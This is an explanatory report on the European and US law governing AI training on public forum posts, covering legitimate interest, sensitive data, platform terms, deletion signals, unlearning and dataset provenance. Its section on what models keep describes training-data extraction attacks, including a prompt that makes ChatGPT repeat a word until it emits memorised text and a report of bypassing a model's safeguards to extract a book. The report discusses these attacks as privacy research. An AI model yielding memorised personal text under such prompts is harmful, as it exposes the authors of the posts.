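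A collector might reply that it can't trace the account and doesn't want to. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar argument in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on September 4, 2025. The case followed the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular Español. According to the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate the bank's former shareholders and creditors. The Board invited their comments and sent some to the consultancy Deloitte with a code in place of each name. Only the Board could match the codes to people. Several people complained that it had never told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

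In *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision*, the law firm Jones Day (2025) identifies three holdings. A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it. Coded data is not always personal data for a recipient. The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, so the Single Resolution Board should have named Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts notes in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* that the GDPR defines personal data identically.

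Forum posts consist largely of opinions, so they relate to their authors. Whether a collector can identify those authors depends on the data it holds. Deloitte could not look up the comments it received, but anyone with the text of a public Reddit comment can search for a sentence from it, find the thread and read the account's other posts. Removing account names from a training file therefore does little to help a developer under the ruling while the threads stay online. The ruling would help more if the developer received messages from a company's private help desk with codes in place of names.

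Under the holding on information, a platform that licenses posts has to tell its European users which companies, or which kinds of company, will receive their posts, even if a buyer has no way of identifying anyone.

### The legitimate-interest test, applied to a chatbot

The GDPR requires a legal ground, such as consent, for every use of personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, thinks consent will rarely work for scraped posts because developers usually can't reach the people who wrote them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation version adopted in July, also state that publishing something, or using a website with no robots.txt file, does not amount to consent. A licence in a user agreement is no substitute, because consent must be specific and freely given,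 and people must be able to withdraw it, whereas Reddit's licence is irrevocable.

Most private developers therefore rely on legitimate interest, which lets them use personal data without consent if the use passes a test of purpose, necessity and balance. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB explained how the test applies to AI models, and the French authority, the CNIL, published its own guidance in June 2025.

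Suppose a bicycle parts company in Ghent plans to fine-tune an open model on 60,000 threads from public cycling forums to build a chatbot that answers customers' questions.

**Purpose.** The interest has to be lawful, precisely stated and real. The Ghent company easily meets this test, because the EDPB lists developing a conversational agent to assist users as an example of a legitimate interest. The Court of Justice accepted in 2024 that a commercial interest can qualify. A plan to "improve our AI" would be too vague. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list every future use, so the EDPB recommends that it describe its objective, for instance as commercial or scientific.

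**Necessity.** The company has to show that training on the threads would serve its purpose and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. It has its own manuals and help-desk transcripts, and it could generate synthetic questions. A trial might show that a model trained on the manuals learns part numbers but not how a beginner describes a clicking noise. That would justify using the threads, though not everything in them. The company could leave out the forums' general chat sections, filter out phone numbers and email addresses, and replace account names with "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2", since the model only needs to tell people apart. The CNIL expects developers to define in advance what they will collect and to delete irrelevant data as soon as they find it.

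**Balancing.** The company then weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Posts about gears are rarely private, which favours the company. But the 60,000 threads involve many people, most of whom will never hear of the project, and developers can't easily remove someone's data from a finished model. The EDPB also warns of a chilling effect, in which people censor themselves for fear that a model could expose them.

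If the post authors' interests outweigh the company's, the company can add safeguards and repeat the balancing test. The EDPB (2024) stresses that these safeguards should not be confused with steps the GDPR requires anyway. Removing unnecessary personal data is already compulsory, so it does not count. An unconditional opt-out, which Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* lists among the EDPB's examples, counts because people using the ordinary right to object must give reasons relating to their own situation.

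In one EDPB example, a company that collects voice recordings from the web to build a voice generator, with no extra protection, can't rely on legitimate interest. In another, the developer of a text model generally can if it takes only freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public, respects copyright opt-outs, limits memorisation, lists its sources and helps people exercise their rights. The Ghent company could probably rely on it too if it published its list of forums, accepted opt-outs for a few weeks before training and tested whether the model repeated posts. It would also have to inform the authors, though for old pseudonymous posts a public notice can be enough.

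### How platform terms affect what users can expect

Users' reasonable expectations count at the balancing stage, and platform terms help to shape them. The EDPB contrasts two content-sharing platforms. One is open to everyone, doesn't prohibit scraping and tells its users that scraping may happen, so they can reasonably expect others to train AI on their data. The other blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and states that it doesn't allow AI development with its users' data, so its users can't reasonably expect such training.

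Reddit's robots.txt file turns away nearly all crawlers and its rules forbid training without approval, so its users have good reason not to expect outside scrapers to train on their posts. But since 2024 its user agreement has told them that the licence covers AI training. This makes training by Google and OpenAI easier to foresee, although the EDPB says that informing people of a use doesn't by itself show that they can expect it.

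The guidelines cover scraping, so they don't directly apply to a company that buys a feed. The company still needs a legal ground, and if it relies on legitimate interest, the same three-part test applies. It can cite the platform's notice and the limits in its contract, but not the author's agreement.

Platforms' measures against scraping also matter before the balancing test begins. The EDPB and the CNIL both tell developers to exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs. Robots.txt therefore has some legal weight in Europe, although a New York judge found it too weak to count as an access control.

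This approach gives platforms a lot of influence over their users' rights. When a platform invites scrapers in, its users have a weaker claim that they didn't expect scraping, even though they had no say in the decision. That seems reasonable for someone who can easily choose another site. It is harder to defend when a support group exists in only one place, and harder still when the users don't know the policy. The EDPB half of the approach takes users' awareness into account by giving weight to technical barriers if people know about them, but few forum users have ever looked at a robots.txt file.

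### Health, sexuality and politics

The GDPR prohibits using certain kinds of personal data unless one of a short list of exceptions applies. These special categories include data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, political opinions, religion, ethnic origin and trade union membership. A developer needs one of these exceptions in addition to its ordinary legal ground, so passing the legitimate-interest test isn't enough.

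The categories of sensitive data are broad. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, the Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner could reveal sexual orientation and so fell under the prohibition. On that reading, a man who mentions his husband while asking about tandem bicycles has posted sensitive data. The Court went further in a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, holding that if someone collects data as a block and can't separate the items, the prohibition covers the whole block even if only one item is sensitive.

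Almost any collection of forum posts will contain one that reveals sensitive data, such as a health condition. In the Ghent company's 60,000 threads, some riders will say that they bought an electric bicycle after a heart attack. If the GDPR's prohibition on processing such data applied in full, nobody could lawfully fine-tune on a large forum without explicit consent or another exception.

#### The exception for data made public

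Sensitive data loses this special protection if the person has "manifestly made" it public. The Court of Justice reads this exception narrowly, though developers would like it to cover everything on an open forum. In the 2023 Meta case, the court ruled that people who enter information on a website or press a button make sensitive data manifestly public only if they have explicitly chosen beforehand, through settings and with full knowledge of the facts, to show it to an unlimited number of people.

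The woman in Lyon who described stopping her antidepressant wrote on a forum that anyone could read. A developer could argue that she knew this, since she posted to reach strangers with the same experience. But the forum may have offered no choice of audience, and she used a pseudonym so that nobody would connect the pregnancy and the medicine with her, which means she did not make it public that the story was hers. This second argument seems the stronger one where a developer's copy can be traced back to her. The EDPB's example of a text model that passes the test assumes that people manifestly made the content public, which leaves the developer to judge each post.

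When someone deliberately makes information public, companies don't automatically gain the right to use other data on the same subject. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded the campaign group noyb, mentioned his sexual orientation at a public panel discussion. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that this didn't entitle Facebook to use other data about his sexual orientation, obtained from outside apps and websites, for personalised advertising.

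#### An argument borrowed from search engines

The EDPB has looked for a way to allow ordinary web collection without abandoning the prohibition. In a 2019 ruling on search engines, *GC and Others*, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to act on a request to remove a result but doesn't have to check every page in advance.

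The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to sensitive data that a developer collects by accident. The developer has to show that its activity resembles a search engine's in relevant ways, that the sensitive data is incidental and left over after filtering, and that it couldn't have reliably detected the data beforehand. It also has to take measures at every stage, including setting filters and excluding sites before collection, deleting any sensitive data it finds afterwards, testing whether anyone can extract such data from the model, and filtering the model's output.

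The comparison between search engines and AI models is open to challenge. A search engine sends people to the original page and drops the link if that page disappears, whereas a model absorbs the text and has no link to remove. The EDPB itself warns that the ruling is not a general exemption.

For fine-tuning, most cases depend on whether the collection is incidental. The Ghent company wants advice about bicycles and does not want posts about heart attacks, so it can use the argument if it filters carefully. A company that builds a chatbot for depression in pregnancy, and chooses the Lyon woman's forum for that reason, is collecting health data on purpose. It would need explicit consent, another exception or an argument that every author had manifestly made the information public. The GDPR also has an exception for scientific research, but it depends on EU or national law and on safeguards,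 and a company building a commercial chatbot would find it hard to qualify.

### People who didn't write the post

Posts on support forums often describe other people, who may never have visited the site. A woman on the survivors' forum may write that her former husband has a drinking problem, that a court convicted him of assault and that her sister had an abortion last year.

The exception for data made public applies only when the person described published it, so the woman can't waive her sister's protection by posting about her. The GDPR also restricts the use of criminal records, even where they aren't in a special category, which protects the husband's conviction.

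Filters work poorly on such passages because a program can spot a phone number by its format, but not a description like "my sister, who runs the bakery by the church". The people described also can't use an opt-out that depends on having an account. The EDPB suggests leaving out publications whose release could expose people to abuse or physical harm, which would include the survivors' forum. Excluding the whole forum is a blunt measure, but it protects the sister even if she doesn't know the post exists.

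### Meta, X and the complaints by noyb

The most prominent European disputes concern platforms that train their own models. A platform knows who its users are and can notify them, which a scraper usually can't. It also holds far more data about each of them.

Meta announced in 2024 that it would train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In June noyb complained to the authorities of eleven countries, arguing that Meta needed people's opt-in consent. Meta paused the plan at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), which leads the EU's supervision of Meta because the company has its European headquarters in Ireland. The DPC then asked the EDPB for a common view, which the EDPB gave in Opinion 28/2024.

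Meta returned in April 2025 with a plan to train on adults' public posts and comments and on their conversations with Meta AI. It offered clearer notices and a simpler objection form. The DPC let it go ahead but asked for a report on how well the safeguards worked.

A German consumer organisation, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's training before it began on May 27. The court refused on May 23. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate purpose and that no less intrusive method would work as well, since the company needed large amounts of data that it couldn't reliably anonymise. In weighing Meta's interests against those of users, the court relied partly on the EDPB's opinion. It also considered that Meta had announced the plan the year before, would use only posts that search engines could find, and would leave out identifiers such as names and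 email addresses. Users could also object or make their posts private.

The court acknowledged that the data would include sensitive information and details about third parties, some of them children, but thought the safeguards reduced the harm enough. This reasoning relies heavily on users being notified. In the survey that noyb commissioned, fewer than half of Instagram and Facebook users recalled the company's messages, which suggests that many people never had a practical chance to object.

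The judges examined the case only provisionally because the application was urgent, and their order doesn't bind courts elsewhere. In August 2025 a court in Schleswig rejected a similar application from a Dutch foundation because the matter was no longer urgent. The Cologne court accepted the legitimate-interest argument for a platform's own users, but its ruling doesn't settle the question for the EU. In July 2026 the EDPB was still reasoning from the 2019 search-engine ruling.

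The Irish authority treated X more severely. X had begun training Grok on European users' public posts before many of them could find the opt-out setting. In August 2024 the DPC applied to the Irish High Court for an order, the first time it had used that power, and X agreed to suspend its use of posts collected between May 7 and August 1. The DPC ended the court case in September after X made the commitment permanent. Meanwhile, noyb had complained in nine countries. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry, which could end in a fine, into whether X had lawfully used public posts to train Grok.

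X was in trouble again in November 2026 because it had used material that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people for training. EconoTimes, citing Politico, reported in *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* that the DPC had called this a serious concern and asked X to stop, and that X had confirmed suspending the practice. The people concerned hadn't necessarily used the agent, so a notice to its users would not have reached them all.

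The Data Protection Commission (DPC) said on December 4 that it had been discussing AI agents and related model training with several global technology companies in recent weeks (*DPC statement on AI agents*, 2026). Most of its work on AI takes this form. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), the DPC's report on its supervision from 2021 to 2025, describes voluntary talks with companies before product launches, separate from formal inquiries. Such talks can change a product before it uses anyone's data, which a fine years later can't do. But people who write posts see little of these talks, and they don't produce rulings that other developers have to follow.

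### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package known as the digital omnibus. A new article, 88c, would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and operate AI. Another change would have narrowed the definition of personal data.

In April 2026 the member states explicitly opposed the AI article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. By October it was back in the draft, despite objections from several governments. Stroebele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia objected that the GDPR should not single out one technology.

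The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on October 21. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, describes the main points for training:

- Under Article 88 bis, as the AI article is now numbered, developers may rely on legitimate interest, and the balancing test remains.
- Safeguards and the right to object apply to all use of personal data for AI, whatever the legal ground.
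- Sensitive data may be present only incidentally. A company that finds it has to delete it or, if that isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's output and away from third parties.
- Coded data doesn't count as personal for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it, but becomes personal again if the recipient passes it to someone who can.

The Council kept the existing definition of personal data and put the rule on coded data in a new Article 25a. Lexie White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EDPB had also opposed changing the definition. The new rule resembles the holding in *EDPS v SRB*, so it would change little for public posts that anyone can find with a search engine.

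Critics see the AI article as a blanket permission. According to noyb, companies would in effect have an overriding interest whenever they used data "in the context of AI", including social media posts from decades ago. That depends on how courts would read the text, since a developer whose use fails the balancing test would still be acting unlawfully. But a court might give less weight to the interests of people who wrote the posts once the legislature had endorsed AI training by name. The group also points out, correctly, that the right to object and the duty to take safeguards already exist, so repeating them gives people nothing new.

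For the Ghent company, the change would mostly confirm what the EDPB already accepts. It would not help with the chatbot built on the health forum, because the company collects that health data on purpose. Large platforms with old archives would benefit most, because the new article would remove much of the doubt about whether they can invoke legitimate interest, which has been their most contested point in court.

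None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, although noyb says Germany supported it. A German vote against the package would not necessarily have been a vote against AI training, because Germany's reported complaints were about other matters, such as cookie rules and the lack of an impact assessment, and it had pushed for looser data protection rules during the negotiations.

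Final negotiations can't start until the European Parliament settles its position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Its two lead negotiators disagree sharply and have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, has said she would accept no compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, of the centre-right, argues that Europe won't have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. Until the institutions agree, the present GDPR governs every use of a European's posts.

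### US rules on changing the terms

The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including broken promises about data. In February 2024, the FTC warned that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to adopt more permissive data practices, such as using people's data to train AI, and announce them only through a quiet, retroactive change to its terms or privacy policy.

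The theory dates from 2004, when the FTC settled with Gateway Learning, the company behind the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' data, then rewrote its policy and applied the new version to data it already held. The FTC made a similar complaint in 2023 against 1Health, a genetic testing company.

LinkedIn's conduct in September 2024 comes close to what the FTC described. 404 Media reported that the company had begun training on members' data before it updated its terms. Reddit announced its deal with Google before its user agreement mentioned AI training, but it had never promised not to license posts. In a case against Reddit, the FTC would have to show that users reasonably understood the old wording to exclude training, which is possible but harder than proving a broken promise.

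In March 2024, days before its shares began trading, Reddit disclosed that FTC staff were conducting an inquiry into its sale, licensing or sharing of users' posts to train AI. The company said it was not surprised by the FTC's letter, given how new the technology and the business were, and did not believe it had engaged in any unfair or deceptive practice. Such inquiries are not public, and many end without an announcement, so this one is not evidence of wrongdoing.

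### What state privacy laws leave out

About twenty US states have general privacy laws, which let residents see and delete their personal data and limit its sale. These laws exempt publicly available information. In California and Virginia, the exemption covers information that a business reasonably believes someone has lawfully made available to the general public. It can also cover information that a person shared with someone else who then published it, unless the person had restricted it to a specific audience.

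The table applies these rules and the GDPR to four posts that a company might use for training.

| Post | GDPR | California and Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymous advice about brake pads on an open forum | Usually personal data, which legitimate interest can cover if the company takes safeguards | Exempt |
| An author's account of her own illness on an open forum | Health data, which also needs an exception such as explicit consent | Exempt |
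| Her account of her sister's illness on the same forum | Health data that the sister never made public | Probably exempt, unless the sister limited who could know |
| A post in a group that admits members by invitation | Personal data, and harder to justify using | Not exempt |

The difference is greatest for the sister. Her protection under European law depends on what she did with the information, whereas these state laws can treat it as public because of what someone else did. US lawmakers have free-speech reasons to avoid a rule that lets people control every public mention of themselves, which would threaten journalism and ordinary conversation. But an exemption written with newspapers and telephone directories in mind also covers a company that copies a whole support forum.

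Even where no exemption applies, an author usually can't sue. State attorneys general enforce most of these laws, and California also has a dedicated privacy agency. Small collectors often fall outside the laws, which generally apply only to businesses above a certain size or volume of data.

Reddit's planned test of a login-only site could have different effects under European and US privacy rules. The EDPB recommends that developers who need extra safeguards exclude social media posts visible only after login, so European users would have a stronger argument against scrapers. In the United States, a company could argue that the site is still open to the general public because anyone can create a free account.

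## What happens when an author deletes a post

Most people who regret a post delete it rather than write to a data protection authority. Deleting a post removes it from the public page but not from copies that others have already made.

Suppose the woman in Lyon published her post about stopping her antidepressant on a subreddit in March. Within a day, an archive copied the thread and a paid feed delivered it to an AI company. The company fine-tuned a model on it in April, and she deleted the post in June.

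### Where copies remain

| Copy | What could remove it | Where that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's backups | Reddit's own procedures and the GDPR | She can't see when Reddit overwrites them |
| A bot's copy in the same thread | The forum's moderators | Some forums make such copies deliberately |
| The AI company's database | The company's contract with Reddit | She can't read the contract or check the database |
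| An archive's or scraper's database | A removal request | She has to know that the copy exists |
| A published dataset | A request to the publisher | People who have downloaded it keep their copies |
| Preference pairs | The same contract, if the company kept the post's ID | Text without an ID is hard to find |
| The model's weights | Possibly the GDPR | Nobody can reliably take out one post |

On r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, a bot immediately copies each new post into a comment so that readers can still follow the discussion if the post disappears (Reagle, 2023, *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*). Deleting the post removes the author's account name but leaves the story in the bot's comment.

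A developer can make up to 55 preference pairs from the eleven replies to the woman's post, and each pair includes a copy of her question.

### How many posts disappear

Reagle took the first 1,000 posts from March 2022 in each of several forums and checked them that August. Authors had deleted 54% of those in r/relationship_advice, 47% in r/Advice and 43% in r/AmItheAsshole. The share was 32% in a group of forums on mental health, addiction and similar subjects, and about 20% in a group on technology. These figures cover only posts that open threads. Comments, which make up most of the training data from Reddit, may last longer.

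Reagle followed 5,390 new posts from three advice forums for 100 days. Most deletions came within the first day or week, and by day 40 authors were deleting only a few posts a day. A collector who waited six weeks before copying anything would therefore avoid most of the posts that people later delete, though the data would be slightly older.

Archives and paid feeds copy posts quickly. In a sample of r/Advice posts from 2018, Reagle found that authors had deleted 15% before the Reddit archive Pushshift reached them, which took at most 19 hours. Authors eventually deleted about 52%, so Pushshift had probably copied more than a third of the forum's posts before their authors deleted them. Pushshift accepted removal requests, but at one point the backlog was more than a year long.

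Reagle interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts. Some did so because they didn't want people viewing their profile to see the post, others because they had solved their problem or received hostile comments. Most were not very worried about copies elsewhere, as long as nobody could easily link the post to their identity or other activity. The people with the most to hide are probably missing from this group, since only 7% of those contacted replied, and under 2% of those using "throwaway" accounts, which people create for a single purpose.

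### Deletion signals

A deletion signal notifies anyone holding a platform's data that a post has been deleted and that they must remove their copies. This duty predates the current debate about AI. In 2017, Twitter's developer policy already required removal within 24 hours.

X's current published versions of the rule differ. Under the developer guidelines, the 24 hours start when a post disappears from the site, whereas under the binding developer agreement they start only on a written request, and developers must otherwise make "all reasonable efforts". When access ends, the guidelines give developers ten business days to delete everything, but the agreement allows that time only for sending X proof of deletion. A careful developer would follow the stricter version each time.

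Developers can't promptly delete their copy of a post unless they know its author has deleted it. As of December 2024, X's documentation described two real-time streams of notices, one about posts and one about accounts, available only with Enterprise, its top tier of access. Developers on X's pay-per-use contract have the same duty to delete, but without the streams they have to look up their stored posts again and pay for each lookup. X also warns that when someone deletes a post, it may not send a notice for every repost, so a developer who stored reposts without the original's ID could keep some of them indefinitely.

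According to Reddit's legal complaint against Anthropic, as described in National Law Review's *Beyond Copyright*, AI companies that pay for a license can access Reddit's archive only through a Compliance API. The API alerts them when users delete content, and their contracts require them to act on the alerts.

Reddit has not published how the Compliance API works, but the *Reddit Compliance Integration Guide* from Socialgist, which resells Reddit data, describes a similar stream of notices for its customers. Since April 2019, these customers have had 24 hours from each notice to update every copy of the post in their systems, including test systems. The four kinds of notice cover posts deleted by the author, edited by the author, removed by a moderator, or missing for no recorded reason. Each notice includes an ID to match against the customer's records.

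The sample notice for a deleted post includes the account name, the forum and a web address containing words from the post's title. The sample notice for an edited comment contains both the old and the new text. A customer who stored all these notices would have a record of who had deleted what. The guide covers copies of the data but does not mention models trained on it.

### Checking again and sharing IDs

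A collector who gets no notices can query the API again and discard any posts that are no longer there. The master's student could check all 200,000 comments in about 20 minutes at Reddit's free rate, so a nightly check is practical. But once Reddit ends public access to its API in March 2027, people without a written agreement will still have their copies and will have no approved way to find out which posts to remove. In this respect the closure reduces users' protection, although Reddit presents it as protecting them.

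Rehydration, where researchers share post IDs instead of text, keeps deleted posts out of new copies, but the dataset shrinks as a result. A list of IDs from r/relationship_advice would lose over half its posts within months, so nobody could repeat the original analysis exactly. The loss may matter less for general collections. In 2018, researchers tried to collect 30 Twitter datasets again, covering 147 million tweets. They recovered fewer of the tweets from older datasets, but the remaining text was largely representative of the original.

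Sharing IDs also protects authors less than it appears to, because someone with old Pushshift files can use an ID to find a deleted post. Labels can cause a similar problem. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* publishes each post's web address with the labels its pipeline assigned. If the author deletes the post, the labels stay public, and so do the words from the post's title that Reddit puts in the address. It would be safer to publish bare IDs and give labels only to researchers who agree to drop deleted posts.

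### What a model keeps

Deleting training data does not change a model already trained on it. For example, Brandwatch, which monitors social media for businesses, told customers that its older Reddit data would be unavailable from September 30, 2026, but that classifiers they had already trained would keep working on the new data. Brandwatch (2026) gave no reason for the change. A model that generates text can sometimes reproduce posts from its training data, unlike a classifier, which only sorts posts into categories.

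*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known demonstration that language models can reproduce their training data. The researchers first prompted nine open models, whose training data was public, with short random snippets from Wikipedia. They had each model generate a billion tokens and searched its training data for matches of at least 50 identical tokens in a row. Between 0.16% and 1.44% of the output matched, and larger models generally reproduced more. Some of the models had trained on The Pile, which includes Stack Exchange answers. Removing duplicate documents before training is a common safeguard, but the two Pythia models trained that way reproduced slightly more text than their counterparts.

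ChatGPT at first seemed to have memorised almost nothing. Nasr and colleagues then found that asking it to repeat one word forever eventually made it stop behaving like a chatbot and produce ordinary internet text. This text included passages from its training data, which appeared at 150 times the usual rate. They recovered more than 10,000 training examples for $200. The attack was specific to that model, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

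Later work has recovered much longer texts. In 2025 researchers found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages from it more than half the time. In January 2026 a team at Stanford reported extracting most of the book, nearly word for word, from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, and almost all of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards. The team extracted only about 4% from GPT-4.1.

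These results don't mean that a model could reproduce the Lyon woman's post. Harry Potter appears on the web in many copies and quotations, whereas her post appears in one thread and a few archives. The 2025 study also found that models had memorised most other books far less. However, developers often train on a small fine-tuning set several times, which makes memorisation more likely, and the 50-token threshold misses short replies. The probability of memorisation is low for any one post, but a company that trains on millions of posts should expect its model to have memorised some of them.

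### Removing a post from a model

The only certain way to remove a deleted post's influence from a model is to train the model again without it. The cost depends on whether the post was used in pretraining or fine-tuning. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million graphics-processor hours to pretrain, which would cost roughly $60 million at $2 an hour. A developer is unlikely to spend that to remove one post. Fine-tuning the student's 7-billion-parameter model on 200,000 comments takes hours on a single processor and costs perhaps tens of dollars.

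The company in the Lyon example used the woman's thread for fine-tuning, so it could return to its March model, remove her post and repeat the April run. It would then have to repeat its later training and safety tests, which usually cost more than the run. The company could reasonably do this every few months for all the deletions since the last run, but not for each one. Repeating the fine-tuning would not help if the post was also in a web crawl used for pretraining.

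Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain text, without retraining it from scratch. One simple method reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, while further training on other text preserves its general ability. Researchers judge the result by comparing it with a model retrained without the text.

By that standard the methods have done poorly. A 2024 benchmark called MUSE tested eight of them. Most reduced word-for-word copying, but only one avoided leaving strong signs of which text the developer had tried to remove. Many also made the model worse at other tasks, and they worked badly when removal requests came one after another, as a forum's deletions would. In another test, unlearned models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. Storing the same models in a compressed format, as people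 often do to run them cheaply, raised this to 83%, so the methods had mostly hidden the information rather than removed it.

A cheaper option is an output filter, which checks what the model writes and blocks passages that match a list. But the company has to keep some record of the deleted post to recognise it, and the filter doesn't apply to copies of the model that people have downloaded.

### The right to erasure in Europe

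The GDPR lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data, for instance if the organisation no longer needs it, used it unlawfully or can't justify keeping it after they object. The organisation normally has a month to respond. It must pass the demand on to anyone it gave the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If it has published the data, it must take reasonable steps to tell others using the data about the demand.

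Deleting a post on Reddit does not send an erasure request to an AI company. If the Lyon woman wants the company to erase her post, she has to find out that it has a copy, and she may have to show that the pseudonymous account was hers. To do so, she might have to give the company the name she used a pseudonym to hide. Research bodies can sometimes refuse such requests because, as Oh and colleagues note, the GDPR allows limits on people's rights where exercising them would seriously impair scientific research.

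The author has a strong claim to have the text erased from a database, particularly since it concerns her health. Her claim against the model depends on whether its weights count as personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in 2024 that they don't, because a language model stores no text about anyone, so people's rights apply only to its inputs and outputs. The EDPB took a stricter view that December, treating a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, directly or through questions, is insignificant.

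The extraction experiments support the EDPB's position, since it is hard to maintain that a model contains no text when anyone with $200 can extract text from it. But they don't settle whether a model contains a particular author's post, because most posts leave no recoverable trace and she has no practical way to prove that hers did. European courts have disagreed on a similar question in copyright law. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because simple prompts reproduced them. A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled that an image generator was not an infringing copy, since it stored none of the pictures it was trained on.

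The CNIL expects developers to consider retraining but accepts output filters where retraining would be disproportionate. If a company trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB says authorities can order it to erase the dataset or even the model.

### American orders to destroy models

The FTC has already obtained orders requiring companies to delete models or algorithms built with people's data. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, promised to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC alleged that the company kept them and used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without properly telling those customers. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models it had built with users' pictures. In 2022, the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their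 parents' permission.

These were settlements, so no court decided whether the FTC could have forced the companies to do this. They also rested on broken promises or on the law protecting children's data, so a scraper that promised authors nothing is harder to pursue this way than a platform that told users deletion would work. Private lawsuits have had milder consequences for models. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books required it to destroy the pirated files but not the models.

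### Does licensing protect deletion?

Reddit argues that only a licence can make an AI company respect deletion. According to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*, Reddit says that its Compliance API automatically passes deletions to licensees, and that without an agreement users can't tell whether their deleted posts remain in a company's training data.

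Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* objects that nobody will retrain a model each time someone deletes a post. It supports some of the protections but calls it unfair to imply to users that AI models can't use their deleted posts.

Both are right, but about different copies of the post. If the AI company in the Lyon example obeys its contract, it deletes the woman's post from its database in June. Its chatbot can then no longer look up and quote the post, and the company doesn't train its next model on it. A scraper could keep the post and train every new model on it for years. The licence therefore makes a real difference to her, which grows with time. But under either arrangement, the April model keeps whatever it learned from the post, and users can't verify deletions by a licensee or a scraper.

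Reddit has also chosen to provide deletion signals only through licensing. It could easily let anyone who holds a post's ID check whether the post still exists. Reagle points out that easy checks would also help people who collect deleted posts. But those people can already compare an old archive with the live site, so withholding the service mainly hurts data collectors who want to respect deletions.

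Reddit could also require companies that license its data to leave deleted posts out of every new training run and to repeat fine-tuning on a fixed schedule. It has not said publicly whether any of its contracts include these terms.

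## How the origin of a dataset is recorded, lost and disclosed

A developer can act on a deletion only if it still knows which of its texts were posts and where it got them. This information, called provenance, tends to get lost as people copy, filter and combine posts. Several large audits since 2023 have measured how much is missing, and California and the EU now require developers to publish some information about their training data.

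### One comment, copied five times

Ben's answer in the thread about salty soup might be reused several times. An archive copies it from Reddit. A student picks out the best cooking threads, uploads them to Hugging Face as a question-and-answer dataset and chooses the permissive MIT licence from a menu. A company merges that dataset with 200 others into a mix for fine-tuning. A start-up trains a model on the mix and publishes the weights. Someone else has the model write 100,000 cooking answers and releases those as a dataset too.

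| Copy | Permission stated | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Archive | None, so Reddit's terms still apply | Any later edit or deletion |
| Cooking dataset | MIT | Reddit's terms, Ben's copyright and often the comment's ID |
| Fine-tuning mix | Apache 2.0, a similar open licence | Reddit's name, unless the company lists every source |
| Model | Apache 2.0 | Usually the list of training datasets |
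| Synthetic answers | Apache 2.0 | Any sign that people wrote the original text |

The student's MIT label is the first false statement in this chain. People can license only the rights they have, and the student has at most a claim to the selection and arrangement of the threads. Neither Ben nor Reddit gave the student a licence, so people who download the dataset get no permission to use Ben's words, even though the label looks the same as a valid one. Trusting the label in good faith isn't a defence to copyright infringement in the United States, though it can reduce the damages.

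OpenAI's summarisation researchers started from a dataset of 3 million Reddit posts with summaries. It is on Hugging Face under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone reuse the posts with credit, although the people who wrote them granted no such licence. The documentation for Stanford's dataset of paired Reddit answers is more accurate. It states that the posts belong to Reddit's users and offers no licence, which is less convenient for people who download the data.

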